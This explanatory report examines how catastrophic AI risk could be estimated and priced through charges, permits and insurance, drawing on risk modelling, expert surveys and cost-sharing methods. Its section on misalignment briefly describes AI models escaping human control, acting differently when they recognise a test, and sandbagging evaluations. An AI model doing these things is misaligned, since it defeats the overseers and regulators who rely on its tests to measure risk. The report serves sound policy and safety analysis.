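# Measuring and verifying catastrophic AI risk as a basis for charges and permits

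## Why a charge on AI risk needs an estimate

When an activity harms people who take no part in it, economists call the harm an externality. The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the harm, called a Pigouvian tax after the economist A. C. Pigou. Under a carbon tax, the best-known example, a power company that burns coal pays for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, which gives it a reason to emit less. Several lawyers and economists now want something similar for catastrophic AI risk, meaning the chance that an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon or bring down a power grid, or that it escapes the control of the people running it. Developers, the companies that train such models, collect the profits, but other people bear most of the risk.

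AI risk has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who once campaigned for carbon taxes, explained the difference in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. People dispute how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does, but they can measure how many tonnes each emitter released. Two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, depending on how much care went into making them safe. The catastrophe also has not happened, so there is no damage to add up. A government that wants to charge for AI risk therefore has to base the charge on an estimated probability.

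### Charge, permit and premium

A catastrophe, for this purpose, is any event above a stated level of deaths or damage. Suppose that a developer's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing one, and that the loss would be $100 billion. That is a little less than the $125 billion of damage that Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives for Hurricane Katrina, or about 10,000 deaths at the $10 million that American agencies put on a life. The expected loss is

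1/10,000 × $100 billion = $10 million a year.

This is the developer's assessed risk, and there are three ways to make the developer pay for it.

A *charge* is a payment to the state proportional to assessed risk. This developer would owe $10 million a year at the full rate.

A *permit* is a right to create a stated amount of assessed risk, under a fixed total. If the government capped the industry's expected loss at $50 million a year, this developer would need a fifth of the permits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly describes risk tolerance as a budget, in which a developer that wants to improve its models' coding can allot more to the risk of cyberattacks.

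A *premium* is what an insurer charges to cover the developer's liability up to a limit. According to Weil, the largest policies now on sale cover around $10 billion. A policy of that size would cost the insurer $1 million a year on average, and the insurer would charge considerably more than that. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds whose buyers lose money if an AI catastrophe occurs, and assumes that buyers facing an expected loss of 2% a year would ask for 10% to 14%. At the same markup, the premium would be $5 million to $7 million for a policy that covers a tenth of the loss.

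### Why liability after the event cannot do the job alone

Courts could instead make developers pay after harm occurs, which would seem to avoid the need for an estimate. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) explains why economists find this attractive. A proper tax on oil tankers would have to reflect the strength of each hull and the value of nearby fisheries, whereas a court only has to measure the spill. In Shavell's model, a state that cannot see how dangerous each firm is does best to tax them all at the average expected harm, so safe firms do too little business and dangerous firms do too much. If the tax also ignores precautions, firms take none. Liability does better on both counts if victims sue often enough.

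It works badly when the harm is larger than the firm. A party that cannot pay for the harm it causes is *judgment-proof*, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss. Society wants the firm to choose the x that minimises

x + p(x)L.

But a firm whose assets y are smaller than the harm L it could cause can lose only y. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y, its spending on care plus its expected loss, so it spends too little on care, or nothing if its assets are small enough. Somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and an electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

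The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that took proper care owes nothing and so has a stronger reason to take it. But a court applying the rule has to know what proper care is, and Weil doubts that even the leading AI companies know how to build safe systems yet.

An AI catastrophe could cost more than the developer responsible is worth. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball on a hypothetical cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage using a model from Anthropic, a company then worth $800 billion. Selling the entire company would cover 16% of the damage. Friedman puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Firms may not voluntarily insure against losses beyond what they can pay, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on others. For someone with $30,000 who buys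 $100,000 of cover, that part is 70%. A government can make insurance compulsory, but only up to the amount that insurers will sell.

In the worst cases, nobody is left to sue or no court is left to hear the case. A state guarantee does not help, because governments are judgment-proof against extinction too, as Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Weil proposes imposing liability before a catastrophe happens. When a model does limited harm in a way that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer ran. He gives the example of a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people together with a one in a million chance of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, these risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths respectively.

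The jury therefore still needs a probability, and most of the award rests on an event that no one has observed. Weil replies that juries only have to be right on average, and that they can infer something about what a developer should have known from how its system failed. Trout expects the estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and suspects that developers would find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil's reply has some force where smaller accidents come first, but if the first serious accident is the catastrophe, there is no earlier case in which to award the damages.

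Payment in advance avoids this. A developer that could never pay $100 billion can easily pay $10 million a year, and Shavell notes in the 2010 paper that a firm can often pay a tax on expected harm in full when it could not pay for the harm itself. He also shows that a tax can be combined with full liability by setting the tax to cover what liability misses. In his model, liability falls short because some victims never sue. He leaves out limited assets, but roughly the same calculation applies. A developer with $20 billion that risks a $100 billion loss already has reason to count $2 million of the $10 million expected loss, so the charge would cover the other $8 million.

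### What an estimate must specify

A figure such as "1 in 10,000" is not enough on its own to base a charge on. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the numerical risk limits that regulators use in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Most of the items below come from that review, and the rest arise because someone has to pay the charge.

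An estimate has to define the event it covers: the kind of harm, its size, and which routes to it count. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but someone comparing the old figure of 30 with the new figure of 100 would think it had more than tripled.

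A risk estimate has to specify a period and an area. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 1,000 over a decade. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit AI because it matches the business year, but that would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. American nuclear rules count the population within 50 miles of a plant. For AI, the area probably has to be the whole world.

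A charge could be based on the risk from one model or from the whole company. If a company has ten models, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a catastrophe, its combined risk is up to 1 in 1,000, or less if the models could all lead to the same disaster. It is also sometimes unclear which company a model belongs to. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a firm that further trains another company's model counts as a developer.

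A charge on deployment doesn't cover models that thieves can steal before release, or the damage a model can do while only the developer's own staff are using it. A charge on training covers both, but the regulator then has to estimate the risk before anyone can test the finished model.

The minimum test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the model (the "but-for" test). That test alone includes many remote effects, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a rule might count only harm that comes directly from developing, deploying or using the model.

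Some dangers, such as cyberattacks, existed before AI. For these, it makes sense to estimate the model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the background risk. Koessler and colleagues want this increase expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

The background risk is the hardest of these to settle, because it may or may not include the risk from a developer's rivals. Suppose five developers release equally capable models in the same month, and together the models create a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, since an attacker would use one of the other four. If each is charged only for its marginal risk, all five owe almost nothing, even though the total risk is 1 in 1,000. A forum comment on *Data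 Taxation*, a proposal to slow AI development by taxing it, argues that timing also matters, because the first company to train a new generation of model adds more risk than the companies that follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved how to keep risk figures comparable, and sensitive to risk that builds up across the industry, when some of the figures are marginal. Even with better measurement, a government would have to choose a rule for dividing the joint risk among the five developers.

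An estimate suitable for setting a charge would therefore be something like the probability that this model, on public release, directly causes more than $100 billion of damage anywhere in the world within twelve months, minus the probability if only last year's models were available.

### How far the comparison with carbon goes

Carbon taxes also rely on estimates. Many installations calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel they burn instead of measuring the gas leaving the chimney. They multiply the amount of fuel by an emission factor, the standard amount of carbon dioxide that each unit gives off. Methane leaks are harder to account for, and researchers check companies' figures against satellite readings. Up to a point, AI risk poses the same problem, but with worse measurements. Testers can find out whether a model gives working instructions for an attack, or how often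 its safeguards fail, much as an inspector can test a fuel.

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk is harder to check than an emission factor. A regulator who doubts an emission factor can burn some of the fuel and measure the gas. Nobody can safely cause AI catastrophes to measure how often they happen, and a regulator learns very little by waiting for one. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe 99.9% of the time if the true annual risk were 1 in 10,000, and about 90% of the time if it were 1 in 100. The charge should be a hundred times higher in the second case, but ten years without a catastrophe would barely help the regulator tell which case is true.

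Koessler and colleagues concluded in 2024 that risk estimates should inform decisions about AI without determining them, because the estimates were so unreliable. A charge would rely on the estimates more heavily, because a rule would convert them into a sum of money. Weil also objects that a regulator who could judge in advance how risky a model was could simply allow or forbid it. He concedes that a tax might still be useful where the model's benefits are uncertain. His own scheme includes compulsory liability insurance, and an insurer, like a tax authority, would have to price the risk before any harm occurs.

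### Existing taxes and current proposals

No government appears to charge for AI risk according to its probability. Faivre and Cen's survey of July 2026 covers a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would make large AI companies pay a one-time levy in stock, and many other measures and proposals. None of these depends on the chance of a catastrophe, which they call "inherently speculative". For the dangers of large models they suggest taxing unusually high profits, and accept that such a tax would not price any particular harm. Their survey is mainly American, so there may be exceptions elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra obligations for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but no payment for risk, and American state laws on frontier AI also rely on obligations and fines.

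Some proposals sound like charges on catastrophic AI risk but address other problems. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models meant to deal with automation's effects on wages and tax revenue. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) is about energy and efficiency.

The main proposals that would make payment depend on catastrophic risk are these:

- Trout's indemnity programme would charge developers a risk-priced fee for each large training run.
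- In a companion paper, Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make developers strictly liable up to a limit and require them to insure, as nuclear operators do.
- Weil would add punitive damages for the disaster that a smaller accident could have become.
- Friedman would make the other AI firms pay whatever the responsible firm cannot, each in proportion to its own riskiness.
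- AI Frontiers' catastrophe bonds would cost a developer more or less according to an independent index of its safety practices.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal backstop, modeled on American nuclear law, for losses too large for private insurers. But the nuclear precedent also shows how pricing can go wrong. According to Trout, the government set its indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant.

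### From estimate to bill

To charge for a risk, somebody first has to break the route to catastrophe into steps and calculate a probability for a particular model. Other experts will arrive at very different figures, and the government must choose one, knowing that the harm from an error depends on whether the figure is used for a charge, a permit or an insurance premium. It must also decide who makes the estimate and who checks it. Developers gain from a low figure and have several ways of producing one, so the government needs payments that reward honest estimates, or audits and penalties, or both. It then has to decide how much to lower the estimate for safeguards, and compare the result with near misses as they occur. Cyber insurers have already tried to price rare losses that hit many customers at once. Where no estimate is reliable enough, the government can still charge for something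 it can measure, such as the computing power used to train the model.

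## How a probability of catastrophe is calculated for one model

American aviation rules require that any failure serious enough to bring down an aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours. That is one crash in about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so no manufacturer could prove it through test flights. Engineers instead break the crash into smaller failures, estimate how often each one happens, and combine the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to AI, dividing the route to harm into steps and quantifying each one.

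### From a scenario to a number

Risk modellers first choose scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, such as a criminal gang that encrypts a small company's files and demands a ransom. For cyberattacks alone, existing lists of attackers, targets and attacks give 560 combinations. The modellers drop the implausible ones and keep a few to represent the rest, favouring attacks that have happened often and attacks in which AI should help.

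They then split each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers (N), the attempts each attacker makes in a year (A), the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success (L). An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes every step. Experts estimate the chance of each step, p₁ to pₖ, assuming that the attacker has completed the one before. The expected loss per year is

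N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × L.

An attacker can complete some steps in more than one way. If the chance of entering a network is a by tricking an employee and b through an unpatched server, the chance that at least one method works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Dividing an attack into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate, but the model then leaves out more of the routes that a real attacker might find.

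The third task is to fill in these numbers for a world without AI, using crime statistics, case histories and expert reviewers. To check the reviewers, the authors sent one of them twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three false ones.

Next, the researchers estimate how much a particular AI model changes each number. Nobody can observe this directly, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one a model can reliably do, and to estimate the chance that an attacker using that model would complete a given step. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, an analyst can use its benchmark score to look up the probabilities.

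For each input, every expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a spread of possible figures for the expected loss, which also reflects how much the experts disagree.

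### A worked example

Suppose that two groups a year try to black out a large region for weeks, and that such a blackout would cost $100 billion. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker enters the power company's network | 20% | 25% |
| Attacker reaches the control systems | 5% | 6% |
| Attacker causes a blackout lasting weeks | 1% | 1% |
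| Chance of catastrophe per year | 2 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $30 million |

The model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of catastrophe and $10 million to the expected loss. At the full rate, its developer would owe $10 million a year.

That bill depends heavily on the figure in the table with the least evidence behind it. An analyst might base the 20% on hundreds of recorded break-ins, but if no attacker has ever caused a blackout lasting weeks, the 1% is a guess. The developer should owe $1 million if the right figure is 0.1%, and $100 million if it is 10%. Because the method multiplies its inputs, an error in the third step changes the bill by the same factor, however good the data on the first two steps are.

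Small errors matter too, because the charge depends on the difference between two estimates. If attackers without the model enter the network 24% of the time, the added loss falls from $10 million to $6 million. If instead the model's availability leads a third group to attack, the added loss rises to $25 million, even though the model is no better at hacking.

### Nine cyberattack models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. They publish one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Attackers get into the network in 60% of attempts, manage to run their own code in 50%, gain administrator rights in 70% and spread to other machines in 65%. With the remaining steps included,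 6.4% of attempts succeed. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each, at about $0.8 million of damage per success, give

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The paper includes a check on whether this is plausible. It implies that each ten-person gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the business earned at that rate, ransom payments would total around $600 million. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024. The two totals are close for a calculation of this kind, but the inputs are less certain than that agreement suggests. The damage figure relies on surveys by the security company Sophos, which put recovery costs for companies of roughly this size at $1.5 million in 2024 and $638,000 in 2025.

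The figures for AI are even weaker. The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither covers everything an attacker has to do. The experts had to use a model's Cybench score to estimate how AI changes the size of ransom payments. Their reasoning was that some of the puzzles involve cryptography, and better encryption might make victims pay more. The authors doubt that Cybench scores have much to do with ransom size.

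Experts are also scarce. The researchers approached 43 and recruited nine, each of whom had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for the ransomware model alone. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI, simulate five experts. They tested this method on the ransomware model, where they could compare its answers with the human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the total increase in risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the simulated figure.

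In seven of the nine models, AI of the level available in October 2025 raised the expected loss, most of all for amateur phishing. The estimate fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, so a charge based directly on these results would give developers a rebate for those risks. The estimate fell partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because of how they stated their uncertainty. Some baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of a very large value, which raises the average. The simulated experts tended to give narrower and more even ranges, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same.

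For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the simulated experts' most likely figure for the total yearly loss with AI was about $103 million. There was a 5% chance that the loss was below $8.8 million and a 5% chance that it was above $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much. The distribution is so lopsided that its average is far above the most likely value, so subtracting the $102 million baseline from the $103 million does not give the added loss. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they think are better suited to comparing risks.

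A charge on catastrophic risk depends on the chance of a single loss above $100 billion. The ransomware baseline instead describes 128 successful attacks a year, each causing less than a million dollars of damage, so there are plenty of past cases to learn from. The authors also asked experts about average losses, and they acknowledge that this probably understates rare and enormous ones.

The method also estimates the risk from a level of ability, assuming that every attacker has unrestricted access to AI at that level. Two developers whose models have the same benchmark scores would get the same figure, even if one had much better safeguards. An analyst would have to add a factor for how often attackers get past those safeguards, and then divide the total among all developers with equally capable models.

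### Measured help and guessed help

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. In an earlier exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and a language model also made little difference (discussed in *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025).

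This trial is better evidence than anything in the cyberattack models because it compares people who have a model's help with people who do not (the two columns of the table above). The cyberattack models rely on experts to judge what a benchmark score implies about real attackers. If experts had guessed that the models in the trial would greatly help novices in the laboratory, the result would be a good reason to lower their estimate.

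If a trial found no significant difference between novices who used an AI model and those who didn't, that would not be a reason to lower the estimate of added risk to zero. Suppose the AI model raises the share of novices who succeed from 5% to 10%. That doubles one of the factors in the risk model, and so doubles the expected loss. A trial with about 75 people in each group would fail to find a significant difference about four times in five.

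The result also applies only to the models in the trial, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks partly because trials are expensive and soon out of date, while anyone can run a benchmark on a new model within days. Some trials are impossible, since nobody can recruit a state's best hackers and randomly give half of them an AI model.

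Laboratory work also does not cover every step leading to a catastrophe. Someone still has to estimate how many people would try to make a pathogen, how many of them could release it, and how many people it would kill. A study by Righetti, which Murray and colleagues review, starts from a hypothetical trial result and estimates how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become. One such result is a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. The trial improves the estimate of one factor in that calculation, but the others still depend on judgment.

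Trials may be most useful for testing the experts' predictions. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before the results of cyberattack trials come in. If the predictions were roughly right for several models, a regulator would have some reason to trust the same experts, or the same benchmark, on a model that had not yet been through a trial.

### Scenarios nobody has listed

A risk model covers only the routes to harm that its builders thought of. Engineers often add a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm happens in a way the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, so an unlisted route adds nothing to the total. They also favour scenarios based on attacks that have happened before, on the grounds that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That seems reasonable for ordinary cybercrime,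 but less so for catastrophes, where there are few past cases and the worst event may well be of a new kind.

Carpenter and colleagues propose lengthening the list with a method they call dark speculation. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened, including what causes them and what might have stopped them. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer will accept and at what price, then estimates how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would cost. The two groups repeat the exercise regularly and learn from each other's work.

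The paper sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Each round of writing moves some events from the third group to the second, where underwriters can price them. An estimate based only on past events leaves out the second and third groups.

Mathematical analysis by Carpenter and colleagues favours keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. Independence also makes sense because a story becomes more convincing as its author adds detail, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. Someone who did not write the story can more easily notice that it depends on a series of unlikely failures. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the exercise to calm some fears as well as raise new ones.

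Dark speculation can't show how much risk its scenarios leave out. If this year's writers produce ten new scenarios that together double the estimated risk, next year's might do the same. A regulator could set the leak term above zero to allow for missing scenarios, but would have little evidence for how large to make it. The regulator would also have to use the same list of scenarios for all developers, because otherwise a company could lower its charge by listing fewer ways its model could cause harm.

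### The Treasury's terrorism data call

The United States already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. A law passed in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, requires insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism, and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Once a year, in what it calls a data call, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers how much they would have to pay. The 2024 data call, which Carpenter and colleagues quote, described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta and specified the street corner, the weight of the explosive and the wind direction.

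In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they attack a large cloud computing provider with malicious software, and customers wait up to a week for service to return (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). The insurers' loss estimates, published in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), total about $14.6 billion. Nearly nine-tenths comes from the cyberattack, and only about $1.6 billion from damaged property and injured workers.

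Carpenter and colleagues want the government to set up the same exercise for AI. They point out that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and that insurers have actuaries and computer models that war-gamers lack. Participation in that programme is compulsory for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond. An AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, but they argue that the damage would still be of kinds that insurers have to estimate anyway, whatever the cause. This is convincing for a failure of cloud services, and perhaps for a regional blackout. It is less convincing for an engineered pandemic that kills a large part of the world's population, because insurers have no experience of anything close to it.

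In the data call, the Treasury asks insurers to estimate what they would pay if the attack took place, but not how likely it is. The expected annual loss from the Virginia attack is $14.6 million if it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and $146,000 if the chance is 1 in 100,000. A regulator can't use the insurers' answers to choose between these figures.

The Federal Insurance Office estimates the likelihood of losses of different sizes with software that simulates cyberattacks thousands of times. In one scenario, ransomware spreads by itself through a widely used operating system. The 61 insurers in the sample would lose nothing in a 1-in-50-year event, $3.3 billion in a 1-in-100-year event, and $49 billion in a 1-in-1,000-year event, for an average of $239 million a year. A charge requires an estimate in this form. But the frequencies come from the software, and its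 designers don't have a thousand years of cyberattack data to base them on.

Insured losses can also be a small part of the harm. The same report cites estimates that WannaCry, a ransomware program that infected about 300,000 computers in 2017, did $4 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $60 million. A charge meant to cover all the harm would therefore also need estimates of uninsured losses and deaths. An AI version of the data call could still improve the damage figure in a risk model, but the number of attempts and the chance of success would have to come from other methods. Dark speculation would have underwriters estimate those too. Their estimates would be guesses, like everyone else's, but underwriters have practice making guesses where errors cost their employers money.

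### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is reliable only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete any step 90% of the time, while the other half complete any step 10% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 50% per step, so multiplying over three steps gives 12.5%. But 36.5% of attackers would complete all three, because those who pass the first step are mostly skilled.

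Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. In this example, an expert should answer 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and 89% for the third. A busy expert with 50 estimates to make could easily answer close to 50% every time, which would make the catastrophe look about a third as likely as it is.

The models leave out some connections. For example, if AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more people will presumably attempt them, but the models estimate the two separately. Fixing this is left to later versions, and for now each expert is expected to allow for it when guessing the number of attackers.

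### Misalignment

Everything so far concerns misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. The other main danger is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and may escape human control. Murray and colleagues believe their method can also handle misalignment, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

Several of the inputs have no counterpart when the risk is an AI escaping control. There is no baseline, because this risk doesn't exist without AI. There are no criminal gangs to count and no police records for estimating how often they succeed. A trial like the one with 153 novices measures how much a model helps people, so it doesn't apply when nobody is asking for help. An analyst would instead have to estimate how often a model is in a position to do serious harm, how often it would try, and whether anyone would stop it. Developers can test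 parts of this by observing a model in staged situations, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it.

A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues note that if tests miss some of a model's abilities, for this or any other reason, every risk model that relies on those tests will underestimate the risk. They expect the chance of this to matter more than any other input. Suppose tests put a model's yearly risk at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that they missed something and the real risk is 1 in 100. The overall estimate is then about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from that 10% chance, which benchmarks don't measure.

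## Choosing a figure when estimates differ by orders of magnitude

People who have studied the same AI risk can disagree about it by a factor of more than a hundred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives estimates from a group of worried specialists and a group of sceptics of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, which roughly means extinction or a collapse that humanity never recovers from. The specialists put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A developer charged in proportion to the risk would owe about 167 times as much under the specialists' estimate as under the sceptics'.

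### What the surveys found

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each of the 24 risks. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

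On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The margin of error on the 21.5% figure, from 17% to 26%, reflects how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion, not how well the panel knows the risk.

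*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were specialists or "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. One question was whether AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 0.01%, and the median AI expert put it at 0.35%. For 2100, the figures were 2.1% and 12%. The experts' figure was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about six times for 2100. This is a problem for a charge on the coming year's risk, because it depends on short-range estimates, where the ratio was larger.

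Individual estimates differed even more. Among superforecasters who didn't answer zero, the highest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. All the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the institute's newest figures, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI advances rapidly, and 0.08% if it advances slowly. For an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

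### Different questions and different answers

Some of this variation comes from asking about different things. The first row below is from Saeri and colleagues, and the others are the Institute's 2026 figures for experts.

| Event | Deadline | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths, $100 billion of damage or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | No new precautions | 21.5% |
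| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% |
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | Rapid AI progress | 1% |
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% |

The 62% is 775 times the 0.08%, although both figures come from the same panel. Much of the difference between 62% and 21.5% comes from their different dates. The Institute's experts thought that if the smaller event happens by 2050, there is a one in four chance that it happens by 2031, which turns the 62% into roughly 15% by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts still look more worried, since their 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks and uses a much higher threshold for deaths.

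The two surveys also summarise opinion differently, with the Institute reporting medians and Saeri and colleagues reporting averages. If nine experts say 1% and one says 60%, the median is 1% and the average is 6.9%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the medians were probably lower than the published averages.

A government also cannot simply add up the 24 risks, because the total depends on how often they occur together. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the chance would be 10% if all 18 always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated but did not ask experts for a combined figure. Their list also includes inequality, environmental harm and false information, which a charge for attacks and loss of control would not cover.

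Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When the Institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was 2%. When it gave respondents in another survey examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. Experts' answers may depend less on wording, but a regulator would still have to use the same wording every year.

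Forecasters still disagree widely when they are asked about the same event, by the same date, in the same words. In the Forecasting Research Institute study, the worried specialists and the sceptics looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the best one to narrow the gap between them, nearly 20 percentage points, by about one point. They were much closer on whether AI would cause a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the specialists put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, so part of their dispute is about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be. In the 2022 tournament, neither side changed its estimates much after four months of discussion, with incentives for persuasive arguments. A regulator would probably have to wait years for the experts to agree.

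### Dividing the world's risk among models

All these figures are for the whole world, but a charge applies to one developer's model. If the government settles on a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for a $100 billion catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 million a year. It could divide this among models according to how much risk each one adds, how capable it is, or how much people use it.

Added risk best fits the purpose of the charge, but using it undercharges developers whose models can stand in for one another, as in the earlier example of five equal rivals. With two unequal models, Alpha and Beta, the expected loss might be $90 million if only Alpha exists, $60 million if only Beta exists, and $100 million if both do. Withdrawing Alpha would reduce the expected loss by $40 million and withdrawing Beta would reduce it by $10 million, so charges for added risk would total $50 million,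 half of the expected loss.

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing joint gains that also works for joint losses. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the participants could arrive. Alpha adds $90 million if it comes first and $40 million if it comes second, so it owes $65 million. Beta owes $35 million, and together they cover the whole $100 million loss. But the method requires a risk estimate for every combination of models, and experts can barely agree on an estimate for a single combination. Ten models have 1,023 combinations.

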